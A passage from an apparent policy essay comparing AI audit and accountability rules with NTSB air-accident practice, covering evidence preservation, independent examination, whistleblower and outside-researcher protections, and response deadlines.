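| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must document their work | None | Auditors can't retaliate against whistleblowers; no clause for outside researchers | None; agency may investigate auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit records | None | General state law protects employees; no clause for outside researchers | None for disputes |
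| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Reports and supporting material, for at least five years | Government can order one | No whistleblower section; no clause for outside researchers | Developer answers verifier in 14 days; officials get a ruling on redactions in 30 |

**Preserved models and logs.** After an air accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Preserving evidence can change the findings years later. In 1989 a cargo door opened on United Airlines Flight 811 near Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The NTSB first concluded that the door had not been properly latched. The parents of one victim, Kevin and Susan Campbell, collected documents and argued that the fault was electrical. In 1990 the US Navy recovered the door from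 the Pacific, and in 1992 the NTSB replaced its report with one that blamed a faulty switch or wiring.

An exact copy of an AI model could let an investigator repeat an incident. Investigators cannot do this with a crashed aircraft, and they could not do it after the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had locked the main model away. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Securing the copy would be harder than storing it, and an investigator would also need the instructions, tools and software that the agents used.

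None of the AI rules clearly requires developers to preserve all this. The FRONTIER Act's "materials supporting the report" might include transcripts, but probably not the model. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order a platform to keep evidence. In January 2026 it told X to keep internal documents about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. A similar order early in an AI investigation would stop developers from routinely deleting evidence before anyone knew to request it.

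A stored copy of a model is of little use if only the developer can open it. The EU's AI Office and, under the bill, the American under secretary could send someone else to examine it, but neither has to, even when a critic finds a serious problem. In Illinois, a second auditor would normally come the following year, and only if the developer chose to change auditors. By then the disputed model might no longer be in use.

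Employees may be the only people who know that an auditor received incomplete records. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois act creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections. The act defines "covered employees" as those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed the same problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which the act extends to reports of violations.

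Outside researchers need protection too, because testing a model aggressively can break the developer's terms of use, and the developer could then close their accounts or sue them. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used data from the platform to criticise it. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a small research group may not be able to afford several months of litigation. Only the EU code directly addresses this risk, and it binds only its signatories.

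Without a deadline, a valid objection may not be answered until after the developer has replaced the model. The NTSB took about a year to reject a 2013 petition on the crash of TWA Flight 800. That delay did little harm 17 years after the accident, but many AI models would be obsolete after a year's delay. Deadlines can also be too short. A developer may be able to describe its plans within the FRONTIER Act's 14 days, but a critic could need months to run an experiment that shows the plans are inadequate.

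The NTSB can't order other agencies to adopt its safety recommendations, but the US transportation secretary must reply to each one addressed to the department within 90 days and explain any refusal. A duty to reply is easier to impose than a duty to accept the advice, and it prevents officials from ignoring a finding. The AI rules contain no equivalent for outside critics. Even a state auditor can have trouble without such a duty, as when New York City declined to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller found in audits of hiring tools.

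A body that had to answer every complaint might receive thousands of weak ones, some from a developer's competitors. It could set a threshold like the NTSB's, which requires new evidence or the identification of a specific error. But that threshold is much harder to meet if the developer has redacted the evidence, so the body would need to read the unredacted report before rejecting a complaint as too vague.
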